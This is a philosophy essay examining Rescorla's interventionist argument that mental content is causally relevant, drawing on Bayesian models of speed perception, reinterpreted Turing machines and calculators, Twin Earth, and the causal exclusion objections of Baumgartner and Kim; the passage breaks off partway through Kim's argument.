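In 2018 Rescorla applied Woodward's account to psychology, with the perception of motion as one of his main examples. The light reaching the eye does not settle how fast an object is moving, because different motions can produce the same pattern on the retina. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, describes a model by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) of how the visual system deals with this. Before any light arrives, the system assigns a probability to each velocity, and slow ones get more than fast ones. This assignment is the prior, and it suits a world in which most things move fairly slowly. The system combines it with the likelihood, which is how probable the pattern of light would be at each velocity:

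p(*v* | *I*) ∝ p(*v*) × p(*I* | *v*),

where *v* is the velocity and *I* the light on the retina. The perceived velocity depends on the result. All this happens without the perceiver's knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 16, and the likelihood is a bell curve centred on the object's real speed, 10 degrees of the visual field per second. The estimate is an average of the two centres, with more weight given to the narrower curve. If the object stands out from its background, the likelihood is narrow. With a variance of 4, for instance, it gives an estimate of 8 degrees per second. If the contrast is low, the likelihood might be as wide as the prior, and the estimate falls to 5.

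People do see objects as moving more slowly at low contrast than at high contrast, which Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, call the "Thompson effect". The model also explains an illusion about direction. When a slanting line drifts past and its ends are hard to make out, its motion is ambiguous. A line that advances at 5 degrees per second at right angles to itself might really be moving at about 7 degrees per second in a direction 45 degrees from that. A prior for slow speeds favours the slower, perpendicular motion, and people do tend to see that motion when lines are faint and appear only briefly.

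So far, we know only that the model fits some illusions well. To establish causal relevance, we need to know what happens when the prior changes. In the invented example, moving the centre of the prior from 0 to 8 would raise the low-contrast estimate from 5 to 9, with the object and the light unchanged.

Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, in *Changing expectations about speed alters perceived motion direction* (2011), used training to try to change people's prior about speed. Over several sessions, they showed one group slow-moving stimuli and another group fast-moving ones. Both groups began with the illusion about direction. It did not change in the slow group, but in the fast group it gradually weakened and then reversed, so that people more often saw the lines moving obliquely. The model implies this result if training had shifted the prior towards high speeds, because the oblique motion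 is the faster of the two. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the Bayesian model fitted the data once the researchers allowed the prior to shift. The prior shifted quickly within each session, and some of the change lasted until the next day.

### Whether the training changed a prior

The experimenters could not set the prior directly. They showed people moving stimuli, which might have affected perception in some other way. The slow group provides evidence that practice alone was not the cause, since those people also had practice and their illusion did not change. But seeing many fast stimuli could have altered how the eye and brain register motion, which would change the likelihood rather than the prior.

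Rescorla discusses a similar difficulty with an experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004). People normally interpret shading as if light came from above, and the experimenters changed this by giving participants visual and tactile evidence of a different lighting direction. The participants must also have acquired other beliefs, such as that they had taken part in an experiment. Rescorla answers that if the Bayesian model is right, such beliefs can affect what people see only by changing the prior, the likelihood or the penalties the system attaches to errors, and that only the prior changed here. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the model, so the experiment is evidence about the prior only to the extent that we already have reason to think there is one.

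Block thinks evolution may have given us perceptual systems that behave as if they used Bayesian inference, without any states that represent probabilities. He cites an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. They responded to risk much as a sensible gambler would, though they have no nervous system with which to represent probabilities.

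Rescorla agrees about the peas. He replies that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth that explains a range of findings, while there are such models of perception and movement. One such model concerns how people judge the distance they have travelled. People often overshoot their target, and one explanation is that they lose track of some of the distance as they add it up. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that people have a prior for slow speeds in their own motion. When they made the visual signs of motion less reliable in a virtual environment, people overshot more, as the slow-speed prior predicts. If the overshooting came from losing track of distance, the change should have made no difference.

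Rescorla also argues from the way priors change. If perceptual systems use priors, that would explain why people's estimates shift to match the stimuli they have recently met. If the systems only behave as if they used priors, the shift needs another explanation. Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior, which is possible but doesn't yet explain the shift. Learning by reward is an obvious candidate, but Petzschner and Glasauer (2011) found that people's estimates of distance drifted towards the average of a session even though they received no feedback after the first few practice trials. For now Rescorla has the stronger argument on this point, although a good non-Bayesian model could change that.

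Even if the prior is real and causally relevant, it does not follow that its content is, because the training presumably changed the prior's vehicle too.

### Explaining without a mechanism

The model of Weiss and colleagues does not specify how neurons store the prior or combine it with what the eye registers. Rescorla thinks it still explains what people see. We can cite the prior to explain why a faint object looks slow without mentioning neurons, just as we can cite the temperature in a tank to explain the pressure without mentioning molecules.

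This brings him into conflict with mechanists, who hold that scientists explain something by describing the parts that produce it and how they work together. Some mechanists set a high standard for such descriptions. The philosopher Carl Craver argued that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but left out the molecular details of how they do so. Rescorla told 3:16 that mechanists also need a way to separate the details that matter from those that do not, such as the gears of the banknote presses in his example about inflation. He thinks that once they have one, their theory will depend mainly on it.

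Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that Rescorla has misunderstood the position. They distinguish two questions. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, we can ask why it popped, and the gas law helps to answer that because it describes how heating affects volume. We can also ask why gases expand when heated. The gas law can't answer this because it only restates the expansion in mathematical form, so we have to look at how the molecules behave. Similarly, a Bayesian model can help to explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly follows Bayes's rule. Offering the model as an answer to the second question would be like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it is dormitive.

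Little is left to dispute on the first question, since Siegel and Craver accept Woodward's account of causal relevance and count the prior as a cause of what people see. They are also right that Rescorla's examples do not answer the second question. Other mechanists, such as Peter Machamer and James Bogen, were less accommodating. They regarded a list of what would happen under various interventions as little better than a behaviourist's record of inputs and outputs.

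Another objection is that, if a good explanation shows how things would have been different, as Woodward holds, a more detailed one might always be better because it covers more possible changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Franklin-Hall and Weslake have both raised this objection. A full account of the neurons would certainly answer more questions than the Bayesian model does, but many of those questions would not be about perceived speed. If two patterns of neural activity encode the same prior and lead to the same estimate, knowing which one occurred does not help us say when the object would have looked faster.

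## Rescorla's argument that content can be causally relevant

Training that shifts people's expectations about speed presumably changes a content and its vehicle together, so we can't use it to determine which of the two affects what they see. With an ordinary computer, we can separate them by changing what the symbols stand for without changing the symbols. Rescorla discussed such systems in *Are Computational Transitions Sensitive to Semantics?* (2012), where "semantics" means content. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argued that computation is insensitive to content in a wide range of systems, including any system that has only derived intentionality.

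That is the negative half of his argument. The positive half concerns systems with original intentionality, such as people. Rescorla presents it in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, published online in 2012 and in print in 2014. He summarised both halves for 3:16, and the numbered steps below follow his summary.

A few philosophers have explored a "semantically-laden" view, on which computation can be sensitive to content. They include Block and Christopher Peacocke, according to the abstract. Rescorla thinks the usual view is right about digital computers but wrong about minds.

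### Reading one tape in two ways

For example, a Turing machine can add a stroke to the end of a row of strokes. It starts in state A on the leftmost stroke. Whenever it scans a stroke, it leaves the stroke in place, moves one square right and stays in A. When it reaches a blank, it writes a stroke and stops.

Suppose the tape reads "11". This stands for 2 to people who count the strokes, and for 3 to people who read it in binary, where the last digit counts ones and the digit before it counts twos.

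| Step | What the machine does | Tape afterwards | Counting strokes | Reading in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | leaves the first stroke, moves right | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | leaves the second stroke, moves right | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | writes a stroke, stops | 111 | 3 | 7 |

The machine does the same things whether we read the row as a count of strokes or as a binary numeral. If we count strokes, it has added 1. If we read the row in binary, it has doubled the number and added 1. The binary result holds for a row of any length, because *n* strokes stand for 2ⁿ − 1, and one more stroke makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is 2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1.

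We can treat the change of reading as an intervention. Let *X* be the number that "11" represents and *Y* the row of marks on the tape when the machine stops. Then

*Y*(do(*X* = 2), *b*) = *Y*(do(*X* = 3), *b*) = 111.

People can switch to binary without touching the tape or the machine, so nothing else that affects the outcome has to change.

One such result would not show that content is irrelevant, just as heating a gas under a sliding lid without changing its pressure does not show that temperature is irrelevant to pressure. Rescorla has to show that a change in content makes no difference under any background conditions, and for machines like this one he can. The machine's state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next, and reinterpreting the symbols changes neither of them, whatever is on the tape and whatever table the machine follows.

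### Two machines that do different arithmetic

Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, describes a more elaborate case of the same kind. It involves a machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. The machine keeps the two numbers in memory locations *a* and *b*. At each stage it divides the number in *a* by the number in *b*, moves the contents of *b* to *a* and puts the remainder in *b*. When *b* holds zero, the answer is in *a*. This procedure is Euclid's algorithm. If we start with 115 and 20, the successive pairs are

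(115, 20) → (20, 15) → (15, 5) → (5, 0),

so the answer is 5.

Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines of this kind in different societies. One society writes numbers in base 10 and the other in base 13, where "115" stands for (1 × 169) + (1 × 13) + 5 = 187 and "20" stands for 26. The second machine goes through the same numerals as the first and also stops with "5", but the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. It went wrong at the first stage, when it wrote "15", which stands for 18 in base 13. The correct remainder when dividing 187 by 26 is 5.

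Rescorla concludes that the second machine does not carry out Euclid's algorithm, because the algorithm's instructions are about numbers and the machine does not follow them. What the symbols represent can therefore determine which computation a machine performs, even when it does not affect which numerals the machine writes.

Switching the first society to base 13 would not show that content affects later computation. A memory location that used to hold a numeral for 15 would then hold a numeral for 18, but the switch changes the content of every numeral directly, so it is no better a test than sawing through the flagpole. In a fair test, people would read the first numeral in base 13 and keep reading the later ones in base 10. The later "15" would still stand for 15, so the content of the earlier numeral makes no difference to the content of the later one.

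### The negative half in steps

We can set out the negative half of the argument as follows:

1. A property of a state is causally relevant to what happens later if and only if some possible intervention on that property would change what happens later.
2. If a system has only derived intentionality, interpreters can change what its symbols represent without changing anything inside the system.
3. When interpreters do this, the system's later steps stay the same.
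4. Therefore, in a system with only derived intentionality, content is causally irrelevant to the system's later steps.

There seems to be a gap before the conclusion, because reinterpreting a machine's symbols is only one way to change what they represent. Someone doubling a number on a calculator can press 3 instead of 2. The calculator then holds a symbol for a different number and displays 6 instead of 4.

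Rescorla can answer that pressing a different key also changes which symbol the calculator holds, and that this symbol leads to the same display whatever it stands for. We know this because reinterpreting the symbol doesn't change the display. The key therefore affects the display by a route that bypasses content, so pressing it is not an intervention on content. This seems right, but a critic can try the same reply against the positive half of the argument.

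The negative conclusion applies only to the machine's own steps. The "Closed" sign on a shop door also has derived content, but if everyone in town agreed to use "Closed" to mean "open", more people would come in. Similarly, an accountant may act on a calculator's answer because of the number it represents. In both cases the content has its effect through people who understand the symbols, while the calculator would have displayed the same symbols whatever they meant.

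Rescorla also thinks that some computing systems have no content to test. His example is a simple lift that serves two floors. It has four buttons and four states, which combine being on the first or second floor with having the door open or closed. One of its rules is that if the lift is on the first floor with the door closed and someone presses "U", it goes to the second floor. The lift's state is just which floor it is on and whether its door is open, so it can follow its rules without representing anything.

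### From water to orange juice

In Rescorla's view, people's thoughts are different because they can be about something without anyone interpreting them. He told 3:16 that he is thinking about water partly because of his causal interactions with the world and how his mental states fit into his overall mental functioning.

Suppose a neuroscientist announces that a woman's desire for water now stands for orange juice. She still walks to the sink. The announcement has not changed the content of her desire, since she still wants water and orange juice would not fulfil that desire. Her behaviour therefore does not show that the content is irrelevant. To change what she wants, someone would have to change something that the content of her desire depends on.

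Now suppose someone manipulates her so that she really does want orange juice. Rescorla argues that this must also change the underlying mental representation, from a representation of water to a representation of orange juice. The new representation leads her to behave differently, and she walks to the refrigerator. The positive half of the argument uses the same test of causal relevance as the negative half:

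5. If a system has original intentionality, what its states represent depends partly on how those states work within the system.
6. So at least some changes in what a state represents also change the underlying representation.
7. At least some of these changes are interventions on content, and they alter later computation and behaviour.
8. Therefore, in at least some systems with original intentionality, content is causally relevant to later computation and behaviour.

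Some ways of making her want orange juice would not be fair tests. If a friend tells her that there is fresh juice on the balcony, she may come to want juice, but she also acquires a belief about where to find it, and the new belief affects where she goes. A proper intervention would change the desire and leave her beliefs alone. If she believes throughout that the water is at the sink and the juice is in the refrigerator, then

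walk(do(desire = water), *b*) = to the sink,

walk(do(desire = orange juice), *b*) = to the refrigerator.

In another background, she believes that both drinks are in the refrigerator, so she goes there whichever one she wants. That does not count against Rescorla, because causal relevance requires a difference in at least one background, not in every background.

### How much the conclusion claims

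Rescorla concludes only that in systems with original intentionality, "at least some interventions on semantic properties will affect downstream computation", and that the transitions of such systems are "at least potentially sensitive to semantics".

The word "some" allows for changes in content that have no effect. If her thought is about water partly because of her past dealings with water, then a different past might have given it a different content without changing her brain now. Philosophers base a well-known objection on cases like this, set on an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. But for Rescorla, content is causally relevant if even one kind of intervention on it alters behaviour.

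The word "potentially" is useful because original intentionality does not make every mental step sensitive to every content. Someone who counts the items on a shopping list in her head gets the same total whether the first item is water or orange juice. But the contents of her thoughts might still affect which shelf she goes to.

This gives Rescorla an answer to the argument for epiphenomenalism about content, which relied on the premise that computation responds only to syntax, never to content. If a computation responds to whatever makes a causal difference to it, the premise is true of a calculator but, if Rescorla is right, false of the woman who wants water, even if her thinking is also computation. He thinks content makes no difference in a digital computer because it "floats free" of the machine's operations, so people can change it as they like. On this account, philosophers who generalised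 from computers to minds mistook a consequence of derived intentionality for a fact about all computation.

A defender of the usual view can accept the facts about computers and explain them differently. Perhaps content makes no difference in a calculator because the calculator is a mechanism, and reinterpreting its symbols is just a convenient way to find this out. The brain is also a mechanism, and we may be unable to reinterpret its symbols only because we did not assign their contents. The negative half of Rescorla's argument is compatible with both explanations, so any reason to prefer his has to come from the positive half.

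### Whether changing the desire is a fair test

An epiphenomenalist will agree that the woman would go to the refrigerator if she wanted orange juice, but will say that giving her this desire also puts a different symbol in her head, and that the new symbol's syntax causes her to go. Rescorla's argument therefore depends on step 7. He needs the manipulation of her desire to count as an intervention on content, and not as a change to her syntax that incidentally changes content.

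The calculator shows why this needs an argument. Pressing 3 instead of 2 changed both what the symbol represented and what the calculator did next, but this did not show that content was relevant, because the symbol itself was responsible for the difference. A critic can say the same about the woman's new mental symbol. Rescorla can reply that we can reinterpret the calculator's symbol without changing the symbol itself and see that the calculator behaves the same, whereas we can't do that with her desire. This is a real difference, but being unable to separate two properties does not show that both have effects. If nobody had paint or coloured lights, people might never see a red poker that wasn't hot, but a poker's colour still wouldn't burn anyone.

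Rescorla therefore needs a closer connection between content and vehicle. Heating a gas raises its pressure by making its molecules move faster and hit the walls of the tank harder. Temperature is still causally relevant to the pressure, because for the gas to be hotter is for its molecules to move faster on average. If the content of a desire is related to its vehicle in this way, then changing the vehicle is part of changing the content, and the manipulation is a fair test. The test is not fair if the relation is more like the one between the poker's colour and its heat.

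Step 5 gives Rescorla some support. If what a state represents depends on how it works within the system, then changing how it works can change what it represents. He also has a more radical reason. He rejects the idea that mental symbols are pieces of syntax to which content is later added, and in *From Ockham to Turing* he defends the view that many mental symbols have their content as part of their nature. If that is true, replacing a symbol for water with a symbol for orange juice itself changes the content, and there may be no separate syntactic change that could explain the effect.

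A critic who agrees with Dennett and Haugeland that mental representations probably lack original intentionality can say that the positive half of the argument does not apply to people. But if all our intentionality is derived, and derived content is causally irrelevant, then the content of a desire makes no difference to what anyone does, which is the conclusion Rescorla was trying to avoid. The critic could instead reject the interventionist test and require a cause to pass energy or force to its effect, but this would also rule out lactose as a cause of enzyme production in *E. coli*.

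It seems more promising to accept original intentionality and the interventionist test but deny step 7. The critic then has to say what the syntax of the woman's desire is, apart from its content, and argue that this syntax would have taken her to the refrigerator whatever it represented. The Twin Earth and causal exclusion objections are two attempts to do this, and Rescorla replies to both.

### A test case from sleeping pills

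Block's example of sleeping pills raises another worry. A chemist can make a pill stop being dormitive only by changing something else about it, such as its chemistry, and a patient who takes the altered pill stays awake. We could conclude, by reasoning like Rescorla's, that dormitivity is causally relevant to sleep, which seems wrong.

An interventionist can reject this conclusion because the pill's dormitivity and its power to put people to sleep are the same thing. We can ask whether one thing causes another only if they are distinct. So Rescorla needs the content of a desire to be distinct from the behaviour it is supposed to cause, and whether it is depends on where the content comes from.

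Suppose that wanting water is just being in a state that sends people wherever they believe there is water. Replacing the desire for water with a desire for orange juice will then change behaviour in suitable circumstances, but only in the way that removing a pill's dormitivity keeps the patient awake. Suppose instead that a desire is about water only because of its owner's past dealings with water. Its content is then clearly distinct from the woman's walk to the sink today, but step 6 becomes doubtful, because a different past might have left the same representation in her head.

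Rescorla avoids both extremes by saying that content comes partly from a state's role in someone's mental functioning and partly from causal interactions with the world. That seems to me the right position for him to take, though he still has to show that content of this kind can be causally relevant.

A desire is about water partly because of how it functions, and that functioning includes much more than causing walks to the sink. The desire may arise when a woman is thirsty, grow stronger when she sees a full glass, combine with her beliefs about taps and bottles, and go away once she has drunk. If she has a broken leg, she can want water all afternoon without walking anywhere. Her desire is therefore distinct from any particular walk, even if wanting water is related to how people tend to behave.

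Her mental functioning also gives Rescorla some reason to accept step 6. If a state now grew stronger when she saw orange juice, combined with her beliefs about the refrigerator, and went away after she drank a glass of juice, something in her head would have to be different. So an ordinary change from wanting water to wanting orange juice plausibly involves a change in the underlying representation. This does not yet prove step 7, because the critic can still describe each of these differences as syntactic.

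### Two systems that go through the same steps

Surprisingly, Rescorla's view also implies that content can be causally relevant in one system and irrelevant in another that goes through matching steps. Suppose a machine goes through the same sequence of symbols as the woman does on her way to the sink, but its symbols are about water only because its makers say so. If the makers announced that the symbols were about orange juice, the machine would carry on as before. In Rescorla's view, the content of the machine's symbols is therefore irrelevant to its movements, while the content of the woman's desire is causally relevant to her walk.

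Two systems can go through the same steps and still differ in what would change their behaviour. Suppose two rooms are both at 20 °C, one because its thermostat is set to 20 and the other because the weather is mild, with its thermostat disconnected from the heating. Turning up the thermostat would warm only the first room. Interventionists take causal relevance to depend on what would happen if something changed, so matching steps don't establish whether content is relevant, though a critic may take them as evidence that it is irrelevant in both systems.

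The comparison with the thermostats is limited because the loose wire is a physical difference between the rooms. If the machine matched the woman only on this one walk, there could easily be a similar difference between them. For example, her desire might respond to thirst and the sight of water, while the machine merely ran through a fixed list of symbols. But if the machine worked just as she does in every situation, step 5 would give us some reason to think that its states had content of their own, which its makers could no longer change by announcement. The more closely the machine resembles her, the harder it is to insist that its intentionality is only derived. Any remaining difference would have to come from its history or surroundings.

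## Objections from Twin Earth and from causal exclusion

If two people could be internally identical and still think about different things, the content of their thoughts might seem to make no difference to what they do. Hilary Putnam described such a pair in 1975, although he was mainly interested in the meanings of words.

### Two planets with different water

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well. Everyone on Earth has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate there, if we ignore the water in human bodies. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that even then "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that speakers on each planet had dealt with.

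Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. In his best-known example, a man believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up, with the same inner history, among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief, which could have been true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses "externalism" for the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. Content that depends on such things is called wide content. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, calls externalism the received view in semantics.

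Suppose the woman who wants water has a duplicate on Twin Earth. The duplicate wants XYZ, since that is the liquid she has drunk all her life, and she too walks to the sink. So if we keep the woman's brain as it is and change only her past and her surroundings, the content of her desire changes but her walk does not:

walk(do(surroundings = Earth), brain) = walk(do(surroundings = Twin Earth), brain) = to the sink.

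Some philosophers have concluded that only local properties, those inside the thinker, can cause behaviour. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) attributes to Colin McGinn the argument that content can affect behaviour only through the body's motor system, which need not be able to respond to the distant things a thought is about. Fred Dretske compared content, on this picture, to a brick's place of origin. If a brick from Hoboken breaks a window, it doesn't matter that it came from Hoboken. Similarly, a shopkeeper accepts a genuine 20-dollar bill because of how it looks, and would accept a good forgery for the same reason.

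The thought experiment describes a change in content that does not change behaviour. Rescorla claims only that some change in content would alter behaviour, and a change from water to orange juice may do so even if a change from water to XYZ does not. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, puts the reply in terms of causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. One model includes the woman's brain state and the content of her desire. If we hold the brain state fixed, changing the content has no effect. Another model includes her surroundings and the content. If we hold the surroundings fixed, we can change the content only by changing her brain, and then she may well walk somewhere else. On Woodward's account, a property is a cause if it is a cause in at least one model, so the result for Twin Earth does not make content irrelevant.

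### Whether the test is too easy

This reply may seem to count too many things as causally relevant. Let *X* have two possible values, "someone throws a brick from Hoboken" and "nobody throws anything". Changing *X* changes whether the window breaks, so *X* passes the test. It would still be odd to say that the window broke because someone threw a brick from Hoboken, since a brick thrown from Newark would have broken it too.

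In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include enough to bring about the effect but no irrelevant detail. He described a pigeon that pecks at red things and nothing else. When shown a scarlet triangle, it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, so Yablo thought the triangle's redness had a better claim to be the cause. The brick's origin is irrelevant in the same way.

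Proportionality counts against wide content as a cause of the walk, because the woman would still have gone to the sink if she had wanted XYZ. It also counts against her particular pattern of neural activity, since a slightly different pattern could have carried the same desire and led her to the sink. The proportional cause seems to be something she shares with her duplicate and with people whose brains differ slightly from hers. We might describe it as wanting the clear, drinkable liquid that comes out of taps.

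A cause that includes too much detail may still be a cause. If we had shown the pigeon a green triangle instead of a scarlet one, it would not have pecked, so scarlet passes Woodward's test along with red. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner says that proportionality matters to interventionists in explanation but is not part of their definition of a cause. Woodward, commenting on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes proportionality as how fully a causal claim represents the range of dependencies. "It pecked because the triangle was scarlet" is a poor explanation because it wrongly suggests that crimson would have made a difference. "She went to the sink because she wanted H₂O and not XYZ" is a poor explanation for the same reason, but the content of her desire may still be causally relevant.

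### Narrow content as a way out

What the woman shares with her duplicate might itself be a kind of content. Philosophers call content that depends only on what is inside the thinker narrow content. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor treated it as a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a wide content. For the desire that the two women share,

*f*(Earth) = water and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

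Both women have *f*, and it is fixed by what is in their heads, so Twin Earth gives us no reason to think it is causally irrelevant. But *f* doesn't seem to be content in the relevant sense. Nothing fulfils or thwarts *f* until we say which planet we mean, so it looks more like a rule for working out a content than like a content. It is also hard to describe the shared desire in words. If we describe it as wanting "the clear liquid from the taps round here", "here" picks out different places for the two women, and Burge would say that what a person means by "liquid" or "tap" depends on how other people use the word.

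Externalists such as Burge and Ron McClamrock, whom Lalor follows, think we don't need narrow content because duplicates do not behave alike. Lalor's example is Thrifty Theo, who wants to buy briquets for his grill. He could not recognise a briquet and doesn't know that it is compressed coal dust, so he finds a dealer in the yellow pages and buys what the dealer tells him is a briquet. In a community where people use the word for a fuel made of something else, Theo's duplicate makes the same movements but buys that other fuel. Lalor argues that a state's causal powers depend on how we classify what it does, and that psychologists should often classify behaviour by the things people pursue. Theo might phone the dealer, drive round the shops or ask a neighbour, and these movements have little in common except that they are all ways of getting briquets.

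Lalor is right that a description of Theo's muscles would miss this pattern. But the example does not show that wide content accounts for the difference between Theo and his duplicate. Suppose someone moves Theo overnight to the other community. At first his desire keeps its content, because that content depends on the experts and dealers he has relied on at home. But when he phones a dealer, he comes back with the local fuel, as his duplicate would. So the difference in what they buy comes from where they are shopping and not from what they want.

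We could instead describe Theo as trying to buy compressed coal dust, which his duplicate is not doing even if both are in the same shop. That description includes the content of Theo's desire, so this difference between the two men can't be evidence that the content has effects. Egan also argues, in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), that psychologists can use wide terms to describe what they want to explain while classifying the explanatory states narrowly.

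I think Twin Earth limits Rescorla's conclusion but does not refute it. The woman's walk may depend on whether she wants something like water or something like orange juice, but none of her bodily movements depend on whether she wants water or XYZ.

### When the vehicle changes too

To make the woman want juice without changing her surroundings, we have to change the vehicle of her desire, so a critic can say that the vehicle alone sends her to the refrigerator. This is the doubt about step 7 of Rescorla's argument, and Baumgartner (2010), in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, has a precise version of it. He discusses mental properties in general, but we can apply his argument to content:

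1. If content causes the walk, it must be possible to change the content without disturbing any cause of the walk that lies on a path bypassing content.
2. Content is distinct from its vehicle, but it cannot change unless the vehicle changes.
3. The vehicle causes the walk. The vehicle and the content do not cause each other, so the path from the vehicle to the walk bypasses content.
4. Therefore nobody can change the content without disturbing a cause of the walk that bypasses it.
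5. Therefore content does not cause the walk.

Premise 1 follows from Woodward's 2003 conditions on interventions. We can't avoid it by leaving the vehicle out of our model, because those conditions cover every causal route that bypasses content, including routes the model omits.

Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He thinks scientists should find out which mental and biological properties have physical effects, and that a theory of causation should not settle the matter in advance. So he takes the argument to show that one of its premises is wrong.

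Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro had already argued in 2007 that we should not hold the vehicle fixed. When we test whether one thing causes another, we have to hold their common causes fixed, as we would hold air pressure fixed to test whether a barometer's needle causes rain. But they saw no point in asking what would happen if the content vanished while the vehicle stayed the same, because they thought this was impossible. Baumgartner replied that they had given up Woodward's definitions without saying so. He considered a weaker theory on which the test applies only where the required intervention is possible. This theory avoids implying that content is idle only because it implies nothing about content at all. Anyone who thinks that the woman's desire sent her to the sink wants a theory on which this can be true.

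### Woodward's amended conditions

Woodward responded by changing the conditions. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argued that objections like Baumgartner's make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. According to the abstract of Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), an intervention on a higher-level property also changes the lower-level state that realises it, and we should not treat that state as a confounder.

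An experimenter can separate the effect of the useless drug from that of the hope the pill raises by giving other patients a dummy pill, so we can sensibly ask what the drug does on its own. But we cannot make a tank of gas hotter while its molecules keep the same average speed. We don't treat the motion as a confounder because it makes no sense to ask what the heat would do apart from it.

Weslake gives a version of the amendment in terms of models. Two variables can appear in the same model only if each can be set to any of its values independently of the other. A route that bypasses the target disqualifies an intervention only if some model contains the route along with the intervention, the target and the outcome. If the vehicle necessarily fixes the content, no model can contain both, so the vehicle can't provide a disqualifying route.

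Interventionists need something like this rule even apart from mental causation. We can't heat the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin without also changing whether it is above 500 kelvin. If an intervention on temperature had to hold that second variable fixed, we could never test what that much heating does. Weslake points out that we can define a similar second variable for any variable, so without an exemption nothing would cause anything.

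The exemption may be too generous. In *The causal efficacy of composites* (2023), Blanchard argues that interventionists face a dilemma about objects with parts. Nobody can fire a gun without changing some of its particles. If an intervention on the gun had to leave its particles alone, firing the gun would not cause anyone's death. But if the intervention may change the parts, Blanchard says, we will sometimes credit the whole with abilities that belong only to its parts. For instance, setting off a car's alarm changes the state of the whole car and wakes the neighbours, but the seats and tyres do not help to wake them.

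### Whether the exemption covers wide content

The exemption applies where one property necessarily fixes another. On an externalist view, the woman's vehicle does not fix the content of her desire, because her duplicate on Twin Earth has the same vehicle but wants XYZ. Only the vehicle and the surroundings together fix wide content. The vehicle and the content can therefore appear in the same model, and Baumgartner's objection applies again. If we change the content by changing the vehicle, the vehicle affects the walk, but not through the content, and if we change the content by changing the surroundings, the walk is unaffected.

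Weslake answers with the model that leaves out the vehicle and holds the surroundings fixed. In that model, changing the content of the desire changes the walk. But it is not clear that this change meets his conditions. They exclude any intervention that affects the walk by a route that bypasses content, in any model containing the intervention, the content and the walk. A model that also includes the vehicle seems to have such a route.

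Even if the answer works for the woman, it also works for a calculator, a problem Weslake credits Rescorla with noticing. What a calculator's inner state represents depends on the state itself and on how people interpret it, just as wide content depends on a vehicle and its surroundings. Weslake adds the example of a match struck in air, where the presence of air depends on both oxygen and the other gases.

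| Case | Changing only the outer or idle part | Changing only the inner or active part |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's desire | on Twin Earth she still goes to the sink | with a different vehicle she goes to the refrigerator |
| A calculator's inner state | under a new interpretation the display is the same | with a different key the display changes |
| Air around a match | without the other gases the match still lights | without oxygen it does not light |

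Weslake thinks air causes the match to light, but what a calculator's states represent does not cause its display. The case of mental content has the same structure as these two, so interventionists need to explain why content in a mind is more like the air than like the calculator's numbers. Weslake regards this as a weakness in interventionism itself.

One possible remedy is Woodward's condition that an intervention should have the same effect however we bring it about. The calculator's content fails this condition, since changing the key and changing the interpretation have different effects. But Weslake observes that wide content and air seem to fail it too. Anyone who adopts the condition to deal with calculators will probably have to say that wide content does not cause the woman's walk.

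Rescorla has a better reply if he is right that content depends partly on how a state works within the system. People can reinterpret a calculator's symbol to stand for any number, so its inner state places no limit on what it represents. Different surroundings could make the woman's desire a desire for XYZ, but it is hard to see how they could make it a desire for orange juice while it worked the same way in her. So her inner workings may be enough to settle that she wants something like water and not something like juice, though not which waterlike substance. The exemption would then cover the difference between water and juice, and nothing in the calculator would correspond to that difference.

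This reply protects only a difference that the woman shares with her duplicate, which is therefore much closer to narrow content than to wide content. A critic can also call it a difference in how her states function rather than in content. Whether the critic may do so depends on whether we can identify mental symbols without saying what they represent. The vehicle objection fails against whatever part of content her inner workings determine, but interventionists have not yet answered it for wide content as a whole. The same objection applies to experiments that change what a language model represents by changing its inner states.

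### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's argument does not depend on any theory of interventions. He directed it at people who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Applied to the woman's desire, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The content of her desire depends on physical properties but is distinct from them.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
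3. So the movements of her legs have a sufficient physical cause, such as an earlier state of her brain.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from it at that time also causes the event, unless the event has two independent causes, like the death of the man struck by two bullets.
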